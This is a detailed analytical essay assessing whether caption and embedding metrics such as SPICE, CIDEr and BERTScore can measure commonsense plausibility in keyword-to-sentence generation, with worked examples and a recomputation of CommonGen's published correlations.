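The parses below were done by hand, following the rules in *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval* (Schuster, Krishna and colleagues, 2015), which SPICE adopts with small changes. The rules turn a possessive into a *have* relation, so "his dog" becomes (man, have, dog), and turn a verb without an object into an attribute of its subject. The parses are also based on the assumption that the program links *his* and *it* to the nouns a reader would choose, makes the dog the subject of "catch" in "leaps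 to catch", treats "thrown by the boy" like "the boy throws", and does not count *boy* and *man* as synonyms.

| Sentence | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | man, frisbee, dog | (man, throw, frisbee), (dog, catch, frisbee), (man, have, dog) | none |
| Swapped | dog, frisbee, man | (dog, throw, frisbee), (man, catch, frisbee), (dog, have, man) | none |
| Reworded | dog, frisbee, boy | (dog, catch, frisbee), (boy, throw, frisbee) | (dog, leap) |

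The swap breaks all three relation tuples, but the three object tuples still match, so the swapped sentence scores 2 × 3/(6 + 6), or 0.50. The reworded sentence also has six tuples, and three of them match (*dog*, *frisbee* and the dog catching the frisbee), so it scores 0.50 too.

A tie is clearly better than the BLEU and CIDEr results, but a valid metric of plausibility would put the reworded sentence well ahead. SPICE is also the first metric so far to score "a boy throws a frisbee and the dog catches it" above the swapped sentence, though only by 0.55 to 0.50.

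The reworded sentence loses most of its credit because the person throwing the frisbee is a boy instead of a man. If a man threw it, five of its six tuples would match and it would score 0.83, even though BLEU without smoothing would still give it zero. SPICE therefore penalizes a new participant much more than a new sentence construction, even though a boy throwing a frisbee is as plausible as a man throwing one.

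The tie also depends on the parser. If it doesn't identify the dog as the one catching, the reworded sentence's score drops to 0.36. If it only misses the leap, the score rises to 0.55. Such errors happen in practice. Schuster and colleagues found their pronoun step to be 88.5% accurate on 200 image descriptions. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2016) shows a caption in which the parser labelled *swimming* as an object and *dog* as its attribute.

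Kilickaya and colleagues also tested small wording changes. Their reference described a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. A caption describing a man in a life jacket in a small boat on a lake scored 0.40 on SPICE and 2.19 on CIDEr. Replacing *man* with *guy* and *jacket* with *vest* cut SPICE to 0.00 and CIDEr to 0.65. They suspected a parsing error or a failure to match the synonyms and, for CIDEr, unbalanced weights. Moving "in a small boat on a lake" to the front of the original caption left SPICE at 0.40 but lowered CIDEr to 1.32. SPICE is therefore robust to harmless reordering but handles synonyms inconsistently.

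SPICE cannot detect some role reversals. To simplify matching, Anderson and colleagues put only one node in the graph for each kind of object, however many the sentence mentions. "A living man buries a dead man" produces a graph with one man, who is both living and dead, and the relation (man, bury, man). "A dead man buries a living man" produces the same graph, so either sentence would get a perfect score against the other.

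SPICE is partly sensitive to relational errors. Swapping the thrower and the catcher halves the frisbee sentence's score, but the remaining half comes from the objects, which match regardless of who throws and who catches. When a sentence includes all the given words, the nouns among them provide much of that credit automatically. *CapProbe* (2026), a recent method for evaluating detailed captions, criticizes SPICE for matching objects, attributes and relations separately, which breaks the links between them. Its conclusion that SPICE cannot evaluate relational accuracy at all is too strong, given the drop in the frisbee sentence's score.

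### The evidence from image captions

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr against human judgments of similarity. They showed workers a reference and two other sentences, without the image, and asked which of the two was more similar to the reference. With 48 references per image, CIDEr agreed with the majority 84% of the time on photographs. People who predicted the majority's choice from half the references were right 90% of the time. This is good evidence that CIDEr measures resemblance to what people write, but little evidence that it measures whether a sentence makes sense, because the workers weren't asked to judge that.

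The same study found that CIDEr and ROUGE kept becoming more accurate until there were about 50 references, and concluded that five are too few to establish how most people would describe an image. CommonGen has about five per concept set. Lin and colleagues stopped there because the similarity among references levelled off, not because the metrics' accuracy did.

The main evidence for SPICE comes from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, a competition to describe everyday photographs. The organizers collected 255,000 human judgments of captions from the 15 competing systems, as well as human-written and random captions. Anderson and colleagues correlated each metric's average score per entry with people's answers to several questions. The first column of the table shows the correlation with overall quality, measured by how often people judged a caption at least as good as a human one.

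| Metric | Overall quality | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

SPICE owes its reputation to the 0.88 for overall quality. It was also the only metric to rank the human captions first, whereas METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on the 12 systems whose captions for another set of images were available. SPICE still led, but by less, with 0.76 against 0.61 for METEOR and 0.44 for CIDEr.

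It is less clear how much of this applies to plausibility. Correctness is the closest to plausibility of the questions people answered, and SPICE beats METEOR on it by only 0.03. SPICE did much better than the other metrics on detail, which is useful in a caption but has little to do with whether the text makes sense.

Anderson and colleagues also broke SPICE down by type of tuple, and the results count against using it to detect wrong relations. Human captions had an F-score of 0.190 on objects but only 0.023 on relations, and two of the competing systems also scored 0.023 on relations. The human captions came first because they did better on objects and attributes. The relation tuples, the only part of SPICE that the frisbee swap affects, therefore seem to have contributed little to SPICE's success.

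Both metrics also do less well on individual captions. On Flickr 8K, a collection of photographs with expert ratings of their captions, the Kendall correlation with the ratings was 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.42 for METEOR. The experts' correlation with one another was 0.73. *VCRScore* (2025), which proposes a metric that does use the image, found Spearman correlations of 0.45 for SPICE and 0.52 for CIDEr on 17,794 image-caption pairs. On its own smaller dataset, it found about 0.35 for both.

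Another of SPICE's original results has held up poorly. Given two machine-written captions for the same image, SPICE matched people's preference 68.2% of the time in 2016, against 64.6% for CIDEr. *EXPERT* (2025) reports 48.1% for SPICE on such pairs, while CIDEr is almost unchanged at 64.5%. The most likely explanation is how ties were counted. Anderson and colleagues counted a metric as correct if it gave the preferred caption an equal or higher score. SPICE counts whole tuples, so two captions often get the same score, for instance when neither has a matching tuple. CIDEr seldom produces an exact tie. If this explanation is right, SPICE often fails to separate two imperfect sentences, as also happens with the swapped and reworded sentences.

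Cui and colleagues tested the metrics on deliberately damaged captions, including some with two or more words randomly shuffled. CIDEr and SPICE were good at rejecting captions from similar images but worse at detecting damage to sentence structure. Cui and colleagues suggested that both metrics focus on informative words specific to the scene. Most random shuffles produce ungrammatical sentences, so this doesn't quite test whether the metrics detect exchanged roles, but the weakness is closely related.

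The most damaging later result is that CIDEr and SPICE underrate captions written by people. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated captions that four newer systems and people wrote for 500 photographs. They scored each caption from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of what it mentioned and for how much of the important content it covered, then averaged the two scores and subtracted small penalties for problems such as poor fluency. Human captions averaged 4.56 and the best system's 4.25, but CIDEr and SPICE both ranked the human captions fourth out of five. For single captions, CIDEr's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.33 and SPICE's was 0.30 for machine captions alone, falling to 0.23 and 0.21 when human captions were added.

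In one photograph, the spray from a fire hydrant makes a rainbow. A machine caption that mentioned only the red hydrant and the water on the street scored 205.2 on CIDEr, while a human caption that included the rainbow scored 120.5. SPICE ranked human captions above those of the 2015 systems but failed six years later. This suggests that a metric validated on weak systems may stop working once systems reliably produce the expected sentence. Systems tested on CommonGen have improved in much the same way.

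### From captions to concept sets

In captioning, as in translation, the input limits what a correct output can describe. If five people describe a girl on a tennis court and a program describes a giraffe in a field, the program has made a mistake, and the caption's distance from the references is good evidence of that. The same distance is much weaker evidence when the input is a concept set.

The data used to validate caption metrics depend heavily on this difference. In Flickr 8K, people wrote all the captions that the experts rated, but a retrieval program paired them with images, mostly not the ones they were written for. Nearly all of these captions presumably made sense as sentences, and they got low ratings because they didn't match the image. The metrics are best at detecting this kind of mismatch. When one of two human captions belonged to another image, Anderson and colleagues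 found that SPICE scored the right caption higher 96.3% of the time and CIDEr 98.0%. In keyword-to-text generation, it is an error to mark down a sensible sentence because it describes another scene.

Lin and colleagues reply that caption metrics usually assume that outputs and references use similar concepts, and that CommonGen's concept sets ensure they do. The metrics can then compare how the sentences connect those concepts, which requires common sense.

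Human sentences in CommonGen average a SPICE score of 52.4 against the other references for the same words. In the study by Kasai and colleagues, human captions scored 23.7 against four other captions of the same photograph. By this measure, people given the same words agree more than people shown the same picture, although some of the agreement is automatic because the given nouns produce matching object tuples.

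This reply is weak for CIDEr, however, because CIDEr represents how concepts are connected only through which words are adjacent. Its unigram component mostly checks whether the given words appear. Sharing the concepts makes this component less informative, because any two outputs that use all of them with the same inflections get nearly the same credit.

The reply works better for SPICE, but only for the given words. Lin and colleagues expect programs to add people and settings to complete a scene. Each addition creates object and relation tuples that match only if a reference writer added the same thing, as with the boy in the reworded sentence.

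The given words may also fit together in more than one sensible way. *Dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* have only one obvious arrangement, so a relation in the generated sentence that is missing from the references is a reasonable warning sign. But the references for *hand*, *hold*, *walk* and *water* include both couples holding hands and the girl with the bottle. Suppose the only reference is "a couple walks by the water holding hands", which has three objects (couple, water, hand) and two relations, (couple, walk by, water) and (couple, hold, hand). The sentence about the girl, parsed by hand in a similar way, has eight tuples, of which only *hand* and *water* match, so its SPICE is 0.31. "A hand walks by the water holding a couple" has five tuples, matches all three objects and scores 0.60.

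SPICE penalizes an absurd relation as much as a sensible one that differs from the references. The sentence about the girl would have scored higher if one of the roughly five reference writers had mentioned a bottle.

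## Embedding similarity: BERTScore and related metrics

Embedding metrics give partial credit when the generated text has *boy* where the reference has *man*. CIDEr gives none, and neither does SPICE unless WordNet lists the two words as synonyms. Embedding metrics compare vectors that a neural network computes for words or whole sentences, and words with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore is the best known of these metrics, and it was the most common metric based on a neural model among the papers that *Text Generation* (2024) reviewed. Lin and colleagues rejected it for CommonGen, but at least one later benchmark modelled on CommonGen uses it.

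### How BERTScore works

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) builds its metric on BERT, a neural network trained to fill in missing words. BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each. The vector is contextual, meaning it depends on the rest of the sentence, so *catch* gets one vector in "catch a ball" and another in "catch a cold".

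Let *x* be the reference, with tokens *x*ᵢ, and *y* the output, with tokens *y*ⱼ. All vectors have length 1, so the product *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ is the cosine similarity of two tokens. Then

recall *R* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

precision *P* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens. Recall takes each token of the reference, finds the most similar token anywhere in the output, and averages these similarities. Precision does the same starting from the output. The matching is greedy, which means that each token takes its best match regardless of position, even if another token has the same one. When there are several references, Zhang and colleagues score the output against each and keep the highest result.

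*BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT* motivates its metric with an example whose reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match *imported* with *foreign* and *consumers* with *people*.

An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. Like CIDEr, it uses inverse document frequency, but it counts reference sentences instead of images. If idf(*w*) is the weight of a token *w*, recall becomes Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ) maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ), and precision changes in the same way. The weighting sometimes helped a little on translations. On CommonGen it would probably shift weight towards the given words, for the same reason as in CIDEr.

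Raw BERTScore values are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They paired a million sentences at random, took the average score *b* as a baseline, and replaced each score *s* with (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). The raw and rescaled scores they report for translations into English imply a baseline of about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the BERT-like model they recommend for English. A raw score of 0.85 from that model therefore indicates hardly any resemblance. Rescaling applies the same linear formula to every score, so it doesn't change how the metric ranks outputs.

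### What this means for the frisbee sentences

If the vectors ignored context, the swapped sentence would get exactly 1 for precision, recall and F1, because it contains the same ten words as the reference. Only context can lower its score. BERT's vectors for *dog* should differ somewhat between the two sentences, because the dog catches in the reference but throws in the swapped sentence.

In the reworded sentence, *boy* and *thrown* can match *man* and *throws* only approximately, and *leaps* has no real counterpart. BERTScore will rank this sentence first only if giving a word a new role changes its vector more, on average, than replacing the word with a related one. The formulas don't ensure this, so it depends entirely on what the network has learned.

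A different matching rule would not help much. MoverScore, a similar metric from the same year, minimizes the total distance between the two sentences' embeddings instead of finding the best match for each token. Every word in the swapped sentence would still have an identical word to match in the other sentence. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules on translations and found no consistent advantage for either.

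### BLEURT and BARTScore

BLEURT also uses BERT, but it is trained to score text. BERT encodes the reference and the output, and a final layer converts the result into a single quality score (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*). The training data include human ratings of translations, so BLEURT learns to reward what those raters valued, which was mainly fidelity to the reference. BARTScore is the average log-probability that BART, a network that generates text, assigns to the words of one text when given the other.

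### Paraphrases

BERTScore handles rewording better than BLEU does. On individual translations from German into English, its Kendall correlation with human judgments was 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by their similarity to the reference. One had "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000" where the reference had "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs". It ranked 119th by human judgment, 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU.

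BERTScore badly misjudges some translations in the same ranking. "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" is a fair paraphrase of "Currently the majority of staff are men", and people ranked it 77th out of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 525th. Another translation changed a lack of German into a lack of English. People ranked it 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. *German* and *English*, like *foreign* and *imported*, appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors are presumably close, but confusing the two languages ruins the translation.

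### Exchanged roles

The most direct test of exchanged roles in the BERTScore paper uses PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by swapping words. "Flights from New York to Florida" might become "Flights from Florida to New York". Some pairs are still paraphrases and others are not. The table shows the probability that a metric scores a random paraphrase pair above a random non-paraphrase pair, where 0.5 is chance. The middle column is for ordinary pairs of questions from Quora.

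| Metric | Ordinary pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| BERTScore F1, RoBERTa-large | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1, RoBERTa-large with inference training | 0.766 | 0.770 |

BLEU and METEOR fall almost to chance on the swapped pairs, while BERTScore loses much less. The version in the last row loses nothing. Its network had extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which often depends on who did what. This is good evidence that contextual vectors carry some information about roles.

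The PAWS result doesn't show that BERTScore would rank the frisbee sentences correctly, though. Pairs made by word swapping share most of their words whether or not they are paraphrases, so a metric can do well on PAWS even if it is only weakly sensitive to roles. The reworded frisbee sentence also differs from the reference in vocabulary, and BERTScore's sensitivity to roles would have to outweigh that difference.

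*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows how much word overlap affects embedding similarity. It compared how far a decision's embedding moves when someone reverses the decision and when someone restates it faithfully. A natural reversal changes a word or two, and its overlap with the original (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens across the two texts) was about 0.72, compared with about 0.06 for a full restatement. With these natural overlaps, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When the reversals and restatements had matching overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

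Embeddings therefore do respond to reversed meaning, contrary to a common claim, but they respond more to a change of words. This sensitivity is of limited help in scoring generated text, because real outputs differ from the reference in meaning and wording at once. By the same measure of overlap, the swapped frisbee sentence scores 1 against the reference and the reworded one scores 0.19, a wider gap than in the study.

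Exchanged roles may be hard to detect for another reason. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) points out that readers can work out the roles in "the ball was kicked by the boy" from common sense, but must attend to syntax in "the chef was pushed by the painter". Most text is like the first sentence, so a network can often predict missing words without tracking who did what. If it also assigns roles by what is usual, it will treat the man as the thrower in the swapped sentence too, and give that sentence nearly the same vectors as the reference. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the error would be largest for implausible events, which a plausibility metric needs to detect.

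### Negation and other alterations

Negation has received more attention than exchanged roles. Anschütz and colleagues give an example in which BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, gives 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrases the reference but also negates it. They also used DEMETR, a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, to measure how much each kind of damage lowers a score. Negating the sentence lowered the BLEURT-20 score by 0.15, about as much as deleting a noun (0.14). Replacing a word with its opposite lowered it by only 0.09, while substituting an unrelated translation lowered it by 0.81.

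Training can largely correct insensitivity to negation. Anschütz and colleagues trained a small BLEURT model on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of them either negations or paraphrases. Negation lowered the score of the resulting metric, NegBLEURT, by 0.93, compared with 1.64 for an unrelated translation. But shuffling the words lowered it by only 0.05, and on a separate benchmark neither NegBLEURT nor its base model responded to swapped words. Training on negation evidently did not make the metric more sensitive to word order. A larger network might do better, since shuffling lowered the BLEURT-20 score by 0.46.

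For measuring plausibility, insensitivity to word order is a more serious problem than insensitivity to negation. Negation reverses what a sentence claims but often leaves it just as plausible. For example, "The dog doesn't catch the frisbee" is as plausible as "The dog catches the frisbee." A plausibility metric therefore often shouldn't penalize a missing *not*, though a translation metric should.

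Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 metrics on sentences altered in 34 ways, such as changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". They also asked people how much each alteration should lower the score. For several kinds of alteration, the metrics' scores did not match people's answers. Anschütz and colleagues report that negation was one of these kinds, with BERTScore and BLEURT among the metrics tested.

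The same study also found that, in existing ratings of dialogue systems, whether a reply made sense correlated only weakly with most other qualities, including how interesting or engaging it was. A metric that correlates with human ratings of overall quality may therefore still be poor at measuring whether a text makes sense.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for harmful word changes that BERTScore fails to penalize. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%, and changing "This is waiting" to "These is waiting" raised it by 0.52%. But when the study turned such changes into general rules and applied them across a dataset, only some of the changed sentences escaped a penalty.

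All the metrics correlate weakly with human ratings on altered text. *RoMe* (2022), which proposes a competing metric, reports Spearman correlations with human ratings of meaning of 0.07 for BERTScore and 0.04 for BLEU on texts with replaced names. Its own metric reached only 0.19. These results suggest that BERTScore's clear advantage over BLEU on ordinary translations nearly disappears when the errors concern who or what a sentence is about.

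### The choice of variant

BERTScore is a family of metrics, because the user chooses the network, whether to weight rare words more heavily, and whether to report precision, recall or F1. Zhang and colleagues tried dozens of combinations on the 12 COCO challenge entries that Cui and colleagues had used. The table shows system-level Pearson correlations with overall quality for some of these combinations, all without rarity weighting.

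| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| XLNet-large | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

With rarity weighting, results ranged from −0.26 for RoBERTa-base precision to 0.92 for RoBERTa-large recall. The best variant beats SPICE's 0.76, but F1 with RoBERTa-large, the combination that follows from the paper's general advice, falls below METEOR's 0.61. The 0.92 is somewhat suspect because it is the best of dozens of results on only 12 data points.

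Recall beat precision for every network in the table, so its advantage is more than luck. Recall falls when a caption leaves out something the references mention, and people judging captions care about omissions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split on shortened texts. Recall correlated better with ratings of how much meaning survived (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), and precision correlated better with ratings of grammar (0.47, against 0.29 for recall).

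Recall did best on captions, but it looks like the wrong variant for measuring plausibility because it is the least suited to penalizing an absurd addition. If the reference is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" and a program adds "on the moon", every word of the reference still has an identical match, so recall can fall only through small changes in context. Precision also counts the poor match for *moon*. A study that reports a BERTScore without naming the variant is therefore hard to interpret.

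### Sensible and senseless references

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues used BERTScore in a more relevant setting. Each item in their benchmark, MULTICOM, has three words, a sensible sentence that contains them, and a deliberately senseless foil. They had language models write sentences from the three words and measured how similar each output was to the sensible sentence and to the foil. A metric that is sensitive to common sense should give clearly different scores for the two comparisons.

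For the English outputs of the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, BERTScore averaged 0.908 against the sensible sentences and 0.881 against the senseless ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces one vector for a whole sentence, averaged 0.558 and 0.364. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues suggest that BERTScore may not distinguish sensible from senseless sentences well because it mainly measures the similarity of individual tokens. This fits BERTScore's formulas, since the generated, sensible and senseless sentences all contain the given words, and those words match closely in both comparisons.

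Part of the contrast comes from the difference between the two scales. With a floor of 0.83, BERTScore's averages would rescale to 0.46 and 0.30, and the difference of 0.027 would become 0.16, close to the sentence encoder's 0.19. However, the paper says that it used a multilingual version of BERT. Zhang and colleagues' figures for German put that model's floor at just over 0.61, which would make the difference about 0.07. The English floor is probably higher, since the same outputs in Spanish, Dutch and Valencian scored only about 0.77, but the averages alone don't show how much higher.

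MULTICOM's design has a deeper problem. It scores the same output against sensible and senseless references, whereas a validity test would score sensible and senseless outputs against the same reference. This difference matters less than one might expect, because swapping the output and the reference turns BERTScore's precision into its recall and leaves F1 unchanged. The comparison therefore also shows how a sensible sentence and a senseless one would score if the output were the reference. But that reading requires the outputs to make sense, and this comparison includes no ratings of them. People rated only 20 items per language, in a separate part of the study.

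The foils also differ from the sensible sentences in vocabulary, not only in plausibility. A sentence about an invisible man who danced the tango contains words that would not appear in an ordinary sentence about a door. The sentence encoder may be responding to these words rather than to the implausibility. Foils that keep the vocabulary fixed, like the swapped frisbee sentence, would separate these explanations.

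### A narrow range is not a poor ranking

The averages of 0.908 and 0.881 are not enough to judge how well BERTScore ranks sentences, because that depends on how often the sensible sentence scores higher. The metric would rank every pair correctly if the difference were 0.027 each time, but it would be close to useless if the difference varied widely from item to item.

*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) compared 32 systems that continue a children's storybook with a new page. Three language models graded the text of each page from 1 to 10 on criteria such as how naturally it followed the previous page. The systems' average grades ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. Their average BERTScores, multiplied by ten, covered a much narrower range, from 8.02 to 9.08, but still put the systems in roughly the same order as the model judges did (Spearman correlation 0.70). The Pearson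 correlation was lower, at 0.54.

This agreement is with other models, not with people, and it concerns story quality in general. One of the judges' criteria was consistency with the real next page, which BERTScore measures more or less directly. The 32 systems also combine just 13 text-writing models with various image and speech generators, so the correlation is based on fewer than 32 independent systems.

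Hyeon and colleagues also report that the judges gave high grades to the largest models' long pages, but BERTScore rewarded them only modestly. These models wrote more than 200 characters per page, while the real pages averaged 107. In BERTScore, as in SPICE, detail that the reference lacks lowers precision even when it makes sense.

### Rewriting a story after a change

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) tested BERTScore on a task where a new story ending can closely resemble the original without making sense. A program receives a five-sentence story and a replacement for the second sentence, and must rewrite the ending to fit with as few changes as possible. In one story, Pierre decides to be a vampire for Halloween and gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape should become something like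 a brown sweater.

A good answer keeps most of the original ending, so a program can produce text that closely resembles the references by copying that ending. For example, in one story a boy plays soccer, and in the original ending he trips over another player. When the story was changed so that he took up the guitar instead, one model wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song".

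Qin and colleagues collected human ratings for 800 rewritten endings, 300 written by people and 100 by each of five versions of the language model GPT-2. Raters used a three-point scale to judge whether each ending fitted the story's opening sentence, whether it stayed relevant to the original plot, and whether it respected the change. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each metric with each rating.

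| Metric | Opening sentence | Original plot | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Word Mover's Similarity | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Sentence + Word Mover's Similarity | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore, BERT trained further on stories | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The two Mover's metrics match words using older vectors that ignore context. The last column is the closest to plausibility because it covers whether the ending makes sense given what has happened. Only BERTScore correlates positively with it. With 800 endings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.07 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so BERTScore's is probably real, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings. Of the negative correlations, only those for BLEU and ROUGE-L are distinguishable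 from zero.

The difference is likely because BERTScore rewards copying less, not because it detects plausibility. The three models that learned from human rewrites tended to keep the original ending. They scored between 77 and 80 on BLEU, above the 65 for human endings, but their ratings for respecting the change were only 1.46 to 1.82, compared with 2.52 for human endings. Copying raises BLEU and lowers that rating, so the correlation is negative. On BERTScore, the copying models scored about 64, almost the same as models that wrote freely and respected the change more. BERTScore's weak correlation with the original plot, 0.19 compared with BLEU's 0.68, also supports this explanation.

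BERTScore still did not help identify the best writers. The models with no training on these stories scored about 60, and every other system scored between 62.2 and 64.5. The human endings scored 63.6, behind ten of the 14 models, although people rated them well above every model for respecting the change.

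## The original evidence for SPICE

The claim that SPICE is the best metric for CommonGen depends mostly on a single human comparison, which Lin and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark. SPICE had already done well on image captions in tests by Anderson and colleagues, but captions are an easier case for a metric that uses references.

### What the students compared

Lin and colleagues evaluated six systems on 100 concept sets. Five graduate students compared the systems' sentences in pairs, 15 for each concept set and 1,500 in total, with a focus on commonsense plausibility. Lin and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the six sentences for each concept set, then reported how often each system came first, in the top three and in the top five.

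For example, given the words *hand*, *sink*, *wash* and *soap*, T5 produced "hand washed with soap in a sink", which is clumsy but sensible. GPT-2 and UniLM both wrote about hands washing soap, swapping the roles as in the frisbee sentence. The Levenshtein variant that forces in the required words produced "a hand strikes a sink to wash from his soap". To track the students' preferences on sentences like these, a metric would have to be sensitive to more than vocabulary.

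The design has two strengths. The final version of the paper concentrates on plausibility, whereas an earlier version asked people to rank outputs by coverage, fluency and plausibility together. The 100 concept sets were also "covered by all the models". If that means every model used every given word, coverage cannot explain why the students preferred one sentence to another.

The students agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. The paper doesn't specify whether this measures agreement on the ranking of sentences for each concept set or on the overall ranking of systems, which is much easier to agree on.

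### The published correlations

Lin and colleagues correlated each metric's ranking of the six systems with a ranking by "coverage-weighted hit@1 rate", which presumably means the share of first places multiplied by coverage. The Spearman correlations were 0.94 for SPICE, 0.88 for METEOR and ROUGE-2, and 0.78 for BLEU-4.

They dismissed BERTScore in a footnote, saying that it and similar recent metrics correlate poorly with the human results because they focus too much on the meanings of words and too little on the dependencies between them. This explanation is plausible given how BERTScore matches words, but the footnote reports no figure. It also doesn't name the variant, which matters because on image captions the choice of variant alone moved BERTScore from the worst metric to the best.

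The earlier version of the paper did include BERTScore results, for a mostly different group of systems. It subtracted the score of the bare list of given words, and three systems came out below zero because their sentences scored worse than the list. For five of the systems that people ranked in that version, the Spearman correlation works out at 0.70 for BERTScore and 0.90 for SPICE. The two metrics differ only in how they order three weak systems that people scored almost equally (19.5, 19.7 and 20.6, compared with 47.1 for the best of the five). This is too little evidence to confirm or refute the footnote.

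One of the published correlations is slightly puzzling. When six systems are ranked without ties, Spearman's formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/35

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. The sum Σ*d*² is always even, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and 0.771. SPICE's 0.94 is on this list, and 0.88 is probably 0.886 with the last digit cut off. But BLEU-4's 0.78 cannot arise from six untied ranks. It must therefore involve ties, or something other than a plain ranking of six systems.

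### Recomputing the ranks

The paper gives each system's share of first places and its coverage on the whole test set, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The right-hand columns of the table show how each metric ranks the systems.

| System | First places (%) | Coverage (%) | Product | Rank by product | SPICE | METEOR, ROUGE-2 | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.3 | 97.35 | 25.60 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
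| T5 | 26.8 | 95.29 | 25.54 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-Gen | 22.3 | 86.06 | 19.19 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| UniLM | 21.0 | 89.19 | 18.73 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 21.5 | 79.09 | 17.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Levenshtein variant | 3.2 | 94.51 | 3.02 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

BART scores 0.06 higher than T5. With BART ranked above T5, METEOR and ROUGE-2 correlate with the human ranking at 0.94 and SPICE at 0.89. With T5 ranked above BART, SPICE correlates at 0.94 and the other two at 0.89, which is close to what Lin and colleagues published. If the two systems are treated as tied, all three metrics correlate at 0.93.

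SPICE's lead over METEOR therefore depends on the human ranking of two practically equal systems. With only 100 concept sets, a first-place rate of about 26% has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points. A different sample of 100 could easily have put either system ahead.

The recomputation may not match what Lin and colleagues did. They may have measured coverage on the 100 sets only. If every system used every given word in those sets, coverage would be 100%, the weighting would have no effect, and SPICE's correlation would be 0.83. They may also have computed the metrics from an earlier version of the test data, which had one fewer reference per concept set. This would not affect SPICE much. *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists scores that put the five pretrained systems in the same order with either version.

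Using first places is also somewhat arbitrary, since the paper reports top-three places too. The next table shows the correlations for different ways of counting the same human judgments.

| Human ranking based on | SPICE | METEOR, ROUGE-2 | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places × coverage | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same, but with T5 ahead of BART | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
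| First places only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Top-three places × coverage | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Top-three places only | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

SPICE, METEOR and BLEU-4 each come first in at least one row. BLEU-4 does best when top-three places are counted without weighting, because UniLM and BART tie at 69.0% on that measure and GPT-2 moves ahead of BERT-Gen. USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* lists a higher BLEU-4 for BART than for UniLM, contrary to the paper, but BLEU-4's 0.99 would be the same either way because the two models tie.

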